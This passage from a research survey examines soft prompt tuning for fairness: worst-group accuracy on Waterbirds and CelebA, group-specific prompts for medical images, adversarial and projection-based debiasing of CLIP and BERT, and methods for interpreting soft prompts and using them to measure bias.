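| ResNet-50 | Zero-shot | 90.8 | 44.9 | 45.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary prompt tuning | 85.7 | 64.6 | 21.1 |
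| ResNet-50 | GroupDRO | 81.0 | 76.7 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Controllable Prompt Tuning | 81.8 | 79.8 | 2.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | Zero-shot | 88.5 | 34.0 | 54.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | Ordinary prompt tuning | 97.4 | 84.3 | 13.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | GroupDRO | 95.8 | 90.5 | 5.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | Controllable Prompt Tuning | 95.6 | 91.9 | 3.7 |

Compared with ordinary prompt tuning, the method raised worst-group accuracy by 15.2 points in ResNet-50 and 7.6 points in ViT-L/14, but lowered average accuracy by 3.9 and 1.8 points, respectively. GroupDRO achieved most of the worst-group improvement, so using group labels seems to matter more than how the losses are balanced. Giving common groups more weight brought ViT-L/14's average back up to 97.0 percent, with a worst-group accuracy of 90.2 percent.

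On CelebA's hair colour task, Phan and colleagues tested their method with the vision transformer that has no text encoder, but not with CLIP. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 58.3 to 92.0 percent and lowered average accuracy from 95.6 to 93.2 percent.

Reweighting and balancing both need some training images from each group. If every waterbird in the training data were on water, there would be no counterexamples to emphasize. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tests this harder case with a method designed to make CLIP's image representations independent of the background. It reports nearly the same accuracy whether 95 or 100 percent of the training birds are on their usual background.

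### Can birds stand in for people?

Waterbirds is useful for studying shortcuts because researchers control the images' backgrounds and know that the backgrounds are irrelevant to the correct answer. Some researchers also treat it as evidence about fairness. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) includes it alongside several datasets of people.

But results for birds can be a poor guide to results for people. With the same version of CLIP, CoOp raised worst-group accuracy by 15 points on the bird photos in Waterbirds but lowered it by 59 points on the faces in CelebA.

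The misleading cues in Waterbirds and CelebA are also in different places. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) compared how closely different parts of an image match a text about the misleading attribute. On Waterbirds, background patches matched better than the bird did, whereas on CelebA the object matched better than the background. Cropping or hiding the background might help on Waterbirds, but in CelebA the cues about a person's sex are in the face itself.

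Waterbirds also can't represent social questions such as who decides which group someone belongs to, whether past discrimination affected the labels, or how much harm a mistake does. CelebA involves people, but misjudging a celebrity's hair colour does little harm. Its worst-performing group in the CoOp experiment is blond men, who are rare in the data but not generally disadvantaged. That group has only 180 test photos, so each photo accounts for more than half a percentage point of the group's accuracy.

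The choice of groups can also hide a problem. In *Efficient Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, Parkhimchyk (2026) trained prompts to recognize 30 CelebA attributes, including blond hair. The average scores for men and women differed by at most 0.6 points out of 100. These averages could easily hide a failure on blond men, because they combine all 30 attributes and compare all men with all women.

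### Medical images

Parkhimchyk mainly studied medical images, where mistakes can matter much more. The thesis compares five ways to adapt vision transformers that have no text encoder. Three use prompts, namely visual prompt tuning and two variants, GVPT and E2VPT. GVPT trains gates that control how much each layer's prompt contributes, while E2VPT adds trained keys and values to the attention layers and removes unimportant prompts. The other two are full fine-tuning and training only the final classifier.

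The main question was whether to train one prompt on everyone's images or a separate prompt for each racial group. The performance measure was AUC, the probability that the model scores a random image with a condition higher than a random image without it. An AUC of 50 percent is no better than guessing, and 100 percent is a perfect ranking.

When the training data included every group, prompts didn't create larger differences in AUC between groups than full fine-tuning. On a large collection of chest X-rays, the gap between the best and worst of three groups (Asian, Black and White patients) averaged 1.5 points for prompts and 1.6 for full fine-tuning. AUC was highest for Black patients in every case, even though the training data contained five times as many images of White patients.

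The next table shows how AUC changed when each group had its own prompt. The changes are averages over the three prompt methods and over five models for chest X-rays or three for retinal images.

| Images | Training images (Asian / Black / White) | Change for Asian patients | Change for Black patients | Change for White patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 27,721 / 54,095 / 276,122 | −1.7 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
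| Retina, FairVLMed10K | 601 / 1,027 / 5,372 | −1.9 | −0.2 | +1.2 |
| Retina, GF3300 | 700 / 700 / 700 | +0.3 | +1.9 | +1.8 |

On the chest X-rays, separate prompts lowered AUC for Asian and Black patients in all 15 combinations of model and prompt method. The thesis's abstract says that adapting to each group can improve results for minorities, especially with E2VPT. For Black patients, this holds on the balanced GF3300 data, where AUC rose in all nine combinations, but not on the full set of chest X-rays. The nine GF3300 increases are weaker evidence than they seem because they all come from the same 300 test images of Black patients.

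On GF3300, prompts trained on everyone's images had an AUC about 8 points lower for Black patients than for Asian patients, even though the groups had equal numbers of training images. Full fine-tuning had a similar gap. Using separate prompts for each group narrowed the gap to about 7 points.

Groups with similar AUCs can still have different error rates, because AUC measures only how a model ranks images, and a diagnosis requires a cutoff. On the chest X-rays, Parkhimchyk measured how often the models wrongly answered "no finding" for patients who did have one. The thesis's detailed tables appear to swap the headings for this error gap and the AUC gap, since the column labelled as the error gap matches the differences in AUC. If they are swapped, the error rates of the best and worst groups differed by an average of 14 percentage points for prompts trained on everyone, and 12 for full fine-tuning.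 A 14-point gap could mean missing 20 percent of the ill patients in one group and 34 percent in another. Separate prompts reduced the average gap to 12 points, even though they lowered AUC for Asian and Black patients.

The pretrained model may also be a source of unfairness. In *Fair-VPT*, Park and Byun (2024) warn that visual prompt tuning can make classification seriously unfair, and they identify bias in the pretrained vision transformer as a main cause. On CelebA, however, zero-shot CLIP had nearly equal accuracy across the groups, and most of the gap appeared during training. Measuring each group's accuracy before and after training a prompt would help separate these causes.

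## Can soft prompts be trained to reduce bias?

Training a soft prompt to reduce social bias can lower a model's scores on standard bias tests without making it much worse at other tasks. However, the improvement often doesn't carry over to other data or tests, and one such prompt made a language model favour religious stereotypes much more strongly. The clearest example of a debiasing prompt for CLIP uses only two trained vectors.

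### Hiding gender from an adversary

Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, looked at what CLIP does when someone searches a collection of faces for "a photo of a smart person". The top results were mostly men. To change this, they placed two trained vectors (1,024 numbers) in front of every query and trained them against a second network, the adversary:

1. CLIP compares a photo of a face with ten queries, which describe a person as "smart", "dumb", "friendly", "criminal" and so on. This gives ten similarity scores.
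2. The adversary, a small network with two hidden layers, tries to guess the person's gender from those ten scores alone.
3. For ten batches, gradient descent updates the adversary so that it guesses better.
4. For the next ten batches, gradient descent updates the two prompt vectors so that the adversary guesses worse. Steps 3 and 4 then repeat.

If the scores contain no information about gender, ranking photos by score can't favour men or women. But there is an easy way to defeat the adversary, which is to give every photo the same scores, and that would make CLIP useless. Berg and colleagues therefore added CLIP's original contrastive loss, computed on ordinary photos with captions. The prompt minimizes

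$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ is the contrastive loss and $\lambda$ is 0.05.

### MaxSkew and NDKL

The researchers borrowed two measures of bias from work on search engines. The skew of a group compares its share of the top results with a target share:

$$\text{Skew} = \ln\frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{target share}}$$

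Suppose the target is 50 percent men and 50 percent women, and 630 of the top 1,000 photos show men. The skew is ln(0.63/0.5) = 0.23 for men and ln(0.37/0.5) = −0.30 for women. MaxSkew is the highest skew of any group, in this case 0.23. It is zero when every group has its target share.

MaxSkew depends on where one cuts off the list. NDKL (normalized discounted cumulative KL-divergence) avoids this by covering every list length, from the top result alone to the full ranking. It measures how far the mix of groups at each length is from the target, then averages these distances, giving the most weight to the shortest lists. Lower is better, but NDKL can't show which group the ranking favours.

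### The cost to image retrieval

The table shows the results for gender on FairFace, a dataset of faces. The bias scores are averages over many queries, including words that weren't used in training, such as "heroic" and "lazy". Retrieval is the percentage of captions for which CLIP ranks the right photo among its top five. The changes in brackets are relative to CLIP without a learned prompt.

| Training loss | MaxSkew | NDKL | Retrieval |
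|---|---|---|---|
| No learned prompt | 0.233 | 0.104 | 85.9 |
| Adversarial only | 0.073 (−69%) | 0.021 (−80%) | 64.2 (−25%) |
| Contrastive only | 0.247 (+6%) | 0.104 (0%) | 90.6 (+5%) |
| Both | 0.113 (−52%) | 0.036 (−65%) | 88.5 (+3%) |

With a 50 percent target, a MaxSkew of 0.233 means that about 63 of every 100 top results show the same gender, and 0.113 means about 56. Training on both losses therefore removed roughly half of the imbalance, and ImageNet accuracy fell by only about 1 percent.

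The rise in retrieval is less impressive than it looks because the captioned photos used in training came from Flickr, the same source as the retrieval test. Training on them without the adversary raised retrieval by about 2 points more than training with it.

When the prompt is trained on the adversarial loss alone, most of the drop in retrieval seems to come from adding the vectors rather than training them. Berg and colleagues put two untrained vectors in front of the queries, and retrieval fell from 85.9 to 70.1 percent, about three quarters of the total drop. A prompt that makes CLIP's rankings more random will also make them more balanced, so some of the 69 percent reduction in MaxSkew may come from worse retrieval rather than less bias. The version trained on both losses is better evidence that soft prompts can reduce bias, because its retrieval stayed high.

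The soft prompt's small number of parameters helped. When the researchers used the adversarial loss to train some of CLIP's own layers instead, MaxSkew rose to between 0.64 and 0.69. The maximum for two groups with equal targets is ln 2, or 0.693, so nearly all of the top 1,000 photos showed the same gender. In the worst case, retrieval fell to 18.6 percent. A flexible model may be able to raise the adversary's loss by reversing or exaggerating the link with gender faster than the adversary can adapt. A high adversary loss during training therefore does not guarantee a balanced ranking.

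### Other faces and other groups

Berg and colleagues also tested prompts on a second face dataset, UTKFace. These prompts used the adversarial loss alone.

| Trained on | Tested on | Change in MaxSkew | Change in NDKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | FairFace | −69% | −73% |
| FairFace | UTKFace | −37% | +17% |
| UTKFace | UTKFace | −35% | −3% |
| UTKFace | FairFace | −8% | +4% |

The transfer from FairFace to UTKFace is hard to judge because CLIP's initial MaxSkew on UTKFace was only 0.034, so even a large percentage change is tiny in absolute terms. The transfer from UTKFace to FairFace is more informative because CLIP had plenty of bias to remove on FairFace. The prompt trained on UTKFace removed very little of it, perhaps partly because UTKFace has only about a quarter as many training images as FairFace.

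A prompt trained to hide gender on FairFace also lowered MaxSkew for race by 40 percent, from a much higher starting point of 0.549. This could mean that reducing one kind of bias helps with another, but more random rankings would also lower MaxSkew.

The FairFace dataset contains 108,501 real photos, according to Kärkkäinen and Joo's *FairFace*, the paper that introduced it. Most came from Flickr, and others came from sources such as Twitter and online newspapers. Berg and colleagues mistakenly describe the faces as computer-generated and count this as an ethical advantage, since no real person's photo would be used without consent. The mistake doesn't affect the bias scores, but it invalidates their privacy argument. Crowd workers labelled each person's race, gender and age group by looking at the photo, so "gender" in these results is the gender that strangers assigned to a face.

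### Editing CLIP's vectors without a prompt

An earlier method, CLIP-clip, reduces bias in a frozen CLIP without a learned prompt by deleting the entries of CLIP's vectors that reveal the most about gender. Berg and colleagues ran it at several strengths. At one setting it reached the same MaxSkew as the adversarial prompt, 0.073, but kept retrieval at 78.5 percent instead of 64.2. At a milder setting it had a MaxSkew of 0.122 and retrieval of 82.6 percent, both slightly worse than the prompt trained on both losses. That prompt is therefore better for preserving CLIP's abilities, while CLIP-clip can be the better choice for someone willing to give up some retrieval for a larger reduction in bias.

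Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, edit only the text vectors, and their method needs no images or training. They write texts that describe the unwanted attribute, such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", and make their vectors the columns of a matrix $A$. Multiplying any text vector by

$$P_0 = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top$$

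removes everything that points in those directions. If the gender direction were (1, 0), a vector of (0.3, 0.9) for "doctor" would become (0, 0.9).

A few texts define the gender direction only roughly, so Chuang and colleagues correct the matrix with pairs of texts that should mean the same once gender is gone, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". Subtracting one vector of a pair from the other gives a column of a matrix $D$, which has one column for each of the $n$ pairs. With $\lambda$ setting the strength of the correction, the corrected matrix is

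$$P^* = P_0\Bigl(I + \frac{\lambda}{n}DD^\top\Bigr)^{-1}$$

The second factor shrinks any direction in which the pairs still differ.

They tested this with the large ViT-L/14 version of CLIP. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.3 to 68.8 percent on Waterbirds and from 72.8 to 76.1 percent on CelebA, while average accuracy changed by less than 2 points. The group-weighted prompts of Jiang and colleagues reached 86.5 and 88.4 percent, but training them required thousands of labelled photos. Editing the text vectors seems a sensible first step when no such photos are available.

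### Training fair prompts without sharing photos

Organizations may be unable to pool photos of faces because the photos are private. In federated learning, each participant (called a client) trains on its own data and sends only the trained numbers to a central server. Soft prompts suit this arrangement because they are small.

*Mitigating Group-Level Fairness Disparities in Federated Visual Language Models* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2025) combines federated learning with prompts in CLIP's image encoder. Each client trains its prompt and removes the gender direction from the image vectors with a projection much like the one above. The server then averages the clients' prompts, weighting each by its accuracy multiplied by one minus its measured bias. A client with 90 percent accuracy and a bias of 0.2 would get a score of 0.72, and one with 85 percent accuracy and a bias of 0.05 would get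 0.81, so the fairer prompt would get more weight.

For detecting smiles in CelebA, the method reached a balanced accuracy of 91.5 percent, compared with 90.3 percent for ordinary federated averaging. The gap in error rates between men and women (measured as equalized odds) fell from 0.037 to 0.023. Removing the fair prompts raised the gap to 0.034, and removing the projection raised it to 0.029, so both appear to help.

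These results call for caution. The paper gives the accuracy of ordinary federated averaging on smiles as 90.3 percent in one table and at most 60.5 percent in another, and its abstract mentions four datasets although the experiments name only two. Ordinary averaging was only 53 percent accurate on the harder task of telling young faces from old, barely better than guessing, so outperforming it is weak evidence that the new method works. On CelebA ages, the new method had a gap of 0.046, compared with 0.053 for the best rival method, but both figures varied by more than 0.03 between runs.

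Weak baselines are a common problem in this field. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* compared carefully tuned methods for reducing bias in image classifiers and found that most did not reliably beat ordinary training. The methods it lists don't include learned prompts, but the same check would be useful for them.

### Reducing stereotypes in language models

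Menke and Hagendorff got only marginal gains from prompts of 10 vectors, but other researchers have had more success with language models. They mostly use two tests. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. In StereoSet, the model completes a sentence with a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped or an unrelated word. This test gives a similar stereotype score, plus a language score that measures how often the model rates a meaningful word as more probable than the unrelated one. The ideal stereotype score is 50 on both tests. As with BBQ, random answers would look unbiased, so the language score matters too.

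In *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023) compared prompt tuning with prefix tuning and adapters. They used counterfactual data augmentation, which copies sentences from Wikipedia and swaps the words for different groups, so training data with "He is a doctor" would also contain "She is a doctor". They then trained each method to predict words in this balanced text. The table gives their results for gender.

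| Method | Trained parameters | BERT, CrowS-Pairs | BERT, StereoSet | BERT, language | GPT-2, CrowS-Pairs | GPT-2, StereoSet | GPT-2, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 57.3 | 60.3 | 84.2 | 56.9 | 62.7 | 91.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | All | 56.1 | 56.4 | 84.2 | 55.9 | 61.9 | 90.2 |
| Adapters | 304,320 | 51.7 | 56.0 | 85.0 | 52.3 | 60.3 | 90.9 |
| Prefix tuning | 294,912 | 53.6 | 57.8 | 84.8 | 54.7 | 61.4 | 91.2 |
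| Prompt tuning | 12,288 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 84.7 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 91.4 |

Adapters reduced the stereotype scores most in every comparison. Prompt tuning worked about as well as prefix tuning on GPT-2 with one twenty-fourth of the parameters, but it did not improve BERT's CrowS-Pairs score. None of the three methods lowered the language score by more than 0.2 points. Factual knowledge declined slightly more. On one set of facts about people, prompt tuning lowered the share that BERT got right within its first ten guesses from 28.7 to 23.2 percent.

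Sixteen vectors were no longer enough for race and religion, so Xie and Lukasiewicz used 192 or 384. With 384 vectors, BERT's CrowS-Pairs score for religion rose from 62.9 to 83.1, meaning the model chose the stereotyped sentence in about 21 more of the 105 pairs. Its StereoSet score for religion (59.7 before and 60.1 after) and its language score hardly changed, so neither would have revealed the problem.

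The training data is probably part of the cause, because prefix tuning, adapters and full fine-tuning also raised the CrowS-Pairs score for religion, though by less. Xie and Lukasiewicz point out that their word lists for race and religion were shorter than the one for gender and included more ambiguous words. SelfDebias, which requires no training, did better. It gives the model a written description of the bias, identifies which words become more probable, and makes the model less likely to use them. This lowered BERT's score for religion to 56.2 but made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

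### Moving groups closer together

In *ADEPT*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained a prompt directly on the model's internal vectors instead of on balanced text. They call this prompt tuning, but the prompt has 1.97 million parameters for 40 positions in BERT-large, which matches the count for prefix tuning, where keys and values are trained in all 24 layers. The prompt is about 0.6 percent of the model's size.

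ADEPT first averages the model's vectors for male words ("uncle", "father") and for female words ("aunt", "mother"). For each average $e_a$, it measures how close every neutral word $n$ is, compared with the other neutral words:

$$p(n \mid a) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert e_a - e_n\rVert^2/2\rho^2)}{\sum_m \exp(-\lVert e_a - e_m\rVert^2/2\rho^2)}$$

Here $\rho$ is a fixed number that sets how quickly closeness falls with distance. If "science" had a share of 10 percent for the male average and 4 percent for the female one, training would bring the two shares together. A second loss keeps the prompted model's vectors similar to the original model's. This lets words keep their meanings, as long as neutral words are about equally close to both genders.

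The CrowS-Pairs score went from 55.7 to 48.9. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model with the same losses, the score was 52.3, which is further from 50. Across all the StereoSet examples they used, the stereotype score fell from 58.2 to 55.4 and the language score fell only from 84.2 to 83.9. An earlier fine-tuning method, meant to remove gender entirely from neutral words, got a better stereotype score of 51.5, but its language score fell to 58.0.

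The evidence is weaker on a third test, SEAT, which compares the model's vectors for sentences about men and women with those for topics such as science and art. A score of zero means no association. ADEPT brought two of the three scores closer to zero, but changed the one for mathematics and art from 0.42 to −0.57, which reversed the association and made it stronger. Yang and colleagues also used a prompt trained for 500 steps for CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but one trained for ten passes through the data for SEAT, so it is unclear whether any single prompt does well on all three tests.

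### Reducing bias while learning a task

These prompts all aim to make a model fairer in general, whereas *Co2PT* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reduces bias while training prompts for a specific task. It puts 20 trained vectors in every layer of BERT and makes a gender-swapped copy of each training example that mentions gender, such as "The woman is playing the piano" for "The man is playing the piano". A contrastive loss pulls the model's vectors for the two versions together and pushes them away from those of other sentences in the batch. *Co2PT* trains the prompt on this loss and the task's own loss at the same time.

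They measured bias in three tasks. In the first, the model rates how similar two sentences are, and it should rate "A nurse is walking" as equally similar to "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking". In the second, the model decides whether "The woman ate a bagel" implies or contradicts "The nurse ate a bagel". The first sentence does neither, so the answer should always be "neutral". In the third, the model identifies people's occupations from their biographies.

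| Task | Measure | Full fine-tuning | Prompts alone | Co2PT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Average gender gap | 0.282 | 0.321 | 0.058 |
| Similarity | Correlation with correct ratings | 0.883 | 0.889 | 0.884 |
| Implication | "Neutral" answers | 86.8% | 81.2% | 96.5% |
| Implication | Accuracy on ordinary examples | 90.9% | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Occupations | Overall gender gap in points | 2.8 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
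| Occupations | Typical gap within an occupation in points | 11.9 | 12.9 | 12.3 |
| Occupations | Accuracy | 83.0% | 82.0% | 82.4% |

On these measures, ordinary prompts were more biased than full fine-tuning in all three tasks. Co2PT made them less biased than full fine-tuning in the first two, and by a larger margin. Its success in the occupation task is doubtful because, although the overall gap shrank, the typical gap within a single occupation was still larger than with full fine-tuning. Gaps that favour women in some occupations and men in others can cancel out in the overall figure.

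The contrastive loss accounted for most of the reduction in the similarity gap. Adding the swapped sentences as extra training data lowered the gap only from 0.321 to 0.291.

A soft prompt can also help reduce bias by first increasing it. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Tuning Pushes Farther, Contrastive Learning Pulls Closer*, train a prompt that pushes BERT's vectors for gender-swapped sentences apart. They then freeze the prompt and fine-tune BERT itself to bring the vectors back together, on the theory that it learns more from harder examples. BERT's CrowS-Pairs score fell from 57.9 to 51.6 with no loss in its language score. But the method changes all the model's weights, so it loses the main advantages of a soft prompt.

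### Do these methods remove bias or hide it?

A low score on one test may only mean that the bias now takes a form the test doesn't measure. Berg and colleagues cite Gonen and Goldberg, who found that gender bias remained in the distances between supposedly neutral words. For example, "nurse" might no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but still be close to "receptionist" and far from "engineer". A program could then still treat stereotypically female jobs as a group without using gender directly.

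Dong and colleagues found evidence of a similar problem. Auto-Debias, a method that does well on SEAT, had a gender gap of 0.312 after fine-tuning on the similarity task, compared with 0.282 for BERT without debiasing. Adding Co2PT lowered the gap to 0.068. The results for BERT and religion also show that two tests can give sharply conflicting measures of the same bias.

The objection applies especially to the CLIP prompt. The prompt changes only the text vectors, so the image vectors contain the same information about gender as before. The adversary received scores for only ten queries per photo, so a query unlike those ten could still produce a skewed ranking.

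Berg and colleagues partly address this by testing their prompt on another measure. They had CLIP choose labels for faces from a list that included "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". Without the prompt, CLIP gave one of these crime-related labels to 26.9 percent of White faces, 8.8 percent of Middle Eastern faces and 3.0 percent of Black faces. With the prompt, the figures fell to 14.9, 4.5 and 1.7 percent. The prompt had been trained to hide gender, not race or crime, so this is some evidence of a broader effect, although "criminal" was one of the ten training words. The share of Black and White faces that CLIP labelled as animals also rose, from 0.2 to 0.8 percent.

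Another reply is that removing every trace of gender would be a mistake. CLIP can't find "a photo of a woman" without information about gender, and Berg and colleagues accept that a search for 19th-century dockworkers should return mostly men. The method that tried to strip gender from neutral words did damage, which suggests that complete removal can harm language models too. On this view, a prompt only needs to prevent unfair behaviour in the task where people use it. That is a reasonable goal, but a company would need to measure bias in its own application instead of relying on CrowS-Pairs or MaxSkew.

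A stricter test of the CLIP prompt would be to freeze its trained vectors, train a new and larger adversary, and give that adversary scores for queries that weren't used to train the prompt. If the new adversary could still guess gender easily, the prompt would only be effective against the original adversary.

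## Can a soft prompt be read, and can it be used to test a model?

People can read a text prompt to check for biased instructions, but a soft prompt is a list of numerical vectors. Looking up the nearest word to each vector can give a completely misleading impression of what the prompt does. Newer methods often identify the prompt's task correctly, but they reveal much less about how the prompt gets the model to do it, which is where a bias is most likely to go unnoticed.

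Researchers also use soft prompts to test what information a model contains, or which groups it treats worse. These tests assume that a trained prompt brings out what is already in the model. Experiments on factual recall suggest this is only partly true, because a prompt can also learn answers from its own training data.

### Looking up the nearest words

A vector in an input-layer prompt has the same width as a word embedding, so a program can search the vocabulary for the closest words. Lester and colleagues did this with their T5 prompts and found that the five words nearest to a vector often had closely related meanings, such as "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%", whereas the words nearest to random vectors did not. When a vector started from the embedding of a class label, that label usually remained among its nearest words, possibly just because training had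 barely moved the vector. Labels also appeared near several vectors in prompts that had started from random numbers, which is better evidence that training stores the possible answers in the prompt.

For soft prompts trained on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the words nearest to the prompts often included "science", "technology" and "engineering". About 20 percent of BoolQ's questions are about nature or science, so the prompt may help prepare the model for a subject. However, the nearest words made little sense when read in order.

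Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest words can be almost anything. They chose a text, took the matrix $E$ of its embeddings, and trained a prompt $P$ of $p$ vectors to do a task while staying close to $E$:

$$\mathcal{L}'(P) = \mathcal{L}(P) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert P - E\rVert^2}{p}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary task loss and $\gamma$ was 0.01. The experiments used a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters and 62 irrelevant texts, either instructions for other tasks or random sentences. The table gives averages in percent. Overlap measures how closely the nearest words matched the chosen text.

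| Task | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, prompt near irrelevant text | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels (SST-2) | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98 |
| Film reviews, 5 labels (SST-5) | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97 |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 96 |
| Type of answer a question needs (TREC) | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86 |

The words nearest to one prompt for film reviews formed a line of computer code, yet the prompt was about as accurate as an ordinary one. Staying close to a correct description of the task lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 percent, compared with 1.4 percent for staying close to the irrelevant texts.

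The lookup fails because many different vectors have the same nearest word. Suppose "good" is (1, 0), "bad" is (0, 1), and the nearest word is the one with the highest dot product. Then (0.6, 0.5) and (3, 2) both have "good" as their nearest word, but the model's layers can produce very different outputs from them. In larger models, it seems to be easier to find a prompt that works well even though its nearest words are irrelevant to the task. Keeping the prompt near irrelevant text lowered accuracy on the two-label film reviews by 1.2 percent in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2 percent in the largest.

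Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for such prompts, so the nearest words may not usually be this misleading. Still, their results show that harmless-looking words are no evidence that a prompt is harmless. The researchers imagine a company that sells a prompt for ranking job applicants and reassures customers by showing them the prompt's nearest words, even though the prompt discriminates against a minority.

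### Getting a description from the model

Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, had the model itself generate a description of the prompt. Their method, InSPEcT, has four steps:

1. The model processes the soft prompt, and the program saves the vectors that one layer computes at the prompt's positions.
2. The program gives the same model a text containing several task descriptions with their labels, followed by a row of placeholder tokens.
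3. At a chosen layer, the program replaces the placeholders' vectors with the saved ones.
4. The model continues the text. Because of the examples, the continuation tends to be another task description.

The tests used Llama 2 and Llama 3, with 12 prompts for each task. The best descriptions named every label and had a word overlap (ROUGE-1) of 0.8 to 0.9 with descriptions written for comparison. A typical error, for news topics, was "World, Technology, Business, Sports, and Politics", which has four correct labels and one that isn't used in the task. Descriptions improved as the prompts became more accurate. These results exclude TREC, where the prompts did poorly and the descriptions were bad.

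Ramati and colleagues then looked for shortcuts in prompts for SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. In SNLI, some words tend to occur with a particular label for no logical reason. The researchers changed the text in step 2 to ask for the features used for each label, and counted how often these words came up. They became more common during training, while two comparison sets of words became slightly rarer.

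These descriptions also matched the model's mistakes. If 65 percent of the examples containing "outside" really have a certain label, and the model gives that label to 70 percent of them, its bias for that word is 5 percentage points. This bias was generally positive when the description contained suspect words and centred on zero when it didn't.

That is promising, but it is only a correlation. More training may both teach a prompt the shortcut and make the prompt easier to describe. The suspect words also came from an existing list, so the experiment doesn't show that InSPEcT would reveal a shortcut nobody was looking for. The shortcuts it tested were quirks of wording rather than stereotypes about people.

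InSPEcT is also sensitive to the choice of layers. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) found that most of the 1,024 possible pairs of layers in Llama 3.1 8B produce nonsense. They chose the best pair by comparing the pairs' outputs with correct descriptions, which someone inspecting an unknown prompt wouldn't have.

### Training a translator

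Kongsomjit and colleagues instead used LoRA to train a copy of Llama 3.1 to turn soft prompts into text. This required many soft prompts with known tasks, so they built two collections. One has 5,500 artificial datasets, each with 500 sentences and five related labels, such as "star", "comet", "galaxy", "planet" and "nebula". The other has 539 training tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, which includes summarization and translation. They trained a 20-vector prompt for each dataset or task, then trained one translator per collection to produce the labels for the first and the task instructions for the second.

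On artificial datasets held out from training, the translator named on average 80 percent of the correct labels, along with some wrong ones. InSPEcT named none of the correct labels. For the general tasks, the researchers used the translator's descriptions as text prompts and kept the best of ten for each task. About 84 percent of these prompts did at least as well as an instruction with no information about the task.

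The descriptions kept about 32 percent of the soft prompts' performance, with an average score of 0.22 compared with about 0.70. The translator may not have caused most of this loss, because the correct instructions also scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks. A soft prompt seems to contain a lot that a task description leaves out, perhaps including the exact form of the answers.

The general translator identified the labels, at least in part, for six of seven datasets from outside its collection. It described the five-label film reviews as a task about invitations and retweets. Even descriptions with the right labels can contain invented details. For Subj, a dataset of sentences about films, the translator got both labels right but described the texts as Amazon food reviews.

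Even a more accurate translator of this kind wouldn't reveal most biases. If one prompt produces fair judgements of film reviews and another produces judgements that favour male directors, both would have the same correct description in the training data. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator learns what the task is, but not how the prompt solves it. Training the translator on deliberately biased prompts might help.

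Other researchers study how the vectors are arranged instead of trying to translate them into words. In *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that one measure of the vectors' spacing had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy on maths problems. This measure might help predict whether a prompt works, but it wouldn't show what the prompt does.

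### Measuring bias and ability

A soft prompt can be useful for testing a model even if nobody can read it. Tian, Emerson and colleagues (2023), in *Using Soft-Prompt Tuning to Evaluate Bias in Large Language Models*, trained eight vectors to make a model label text as positive, neutral or negative. They tested six sizes of Meta's OPT and two of LLaMA on simple sentences about different groups, such as "I identify as [group] and live a comfortable life". For each group, they compared the rate of one kind of mistake with the average across groups. For example, if 12 percent of the positive or neutral sentences about old people were wrongly labelled negative, and the average was 10 percent, the gap for old people would be +2 points.

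The table shows the number of models with a gap significantly above zero, minus the number with a gap significantly below zero. The maximum is 8. The researchers trained separate prompts on tweets and on film reviews.

| Group | Wrongly negative, tweets | Wrongly negative, reviews | Wrongly positive, tweets | Wrongly positive, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asexual | +4 | +1 | −7 | −8 |
| Bisexual | −5 | −7 | +1 | +5 |
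| Heterosexual | −2 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Homosexual | +7 | +5 | +2 | +5 |
| Other sexualities | −6 | −6 | +3 | 0 |
| Adult | −6 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| Old | +2 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Young | +2 | +3 | 0 | +1 |

Most models wrongly labelled sentences about homosexual people as negative more often than average. Wrongly positive labels were also somewhat more common for this group. The results for age were less consistent, and the gap for old people changed direction depending on the training data. For disability, sentences about chronic illness had a particularly high rate of wrongly negative labels.

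Tian and colleagues argue that soft prompts reveal a model's own bias more accurately than full fine-tuning does, because the weights stay frozen and the prompt is tiny. They didn't fine-tune the same models to check. Taraghi and colleagues' BBQ results give reason to doubt this claim, since training prompts on harmless conversations changed how models answered questions about social groups.

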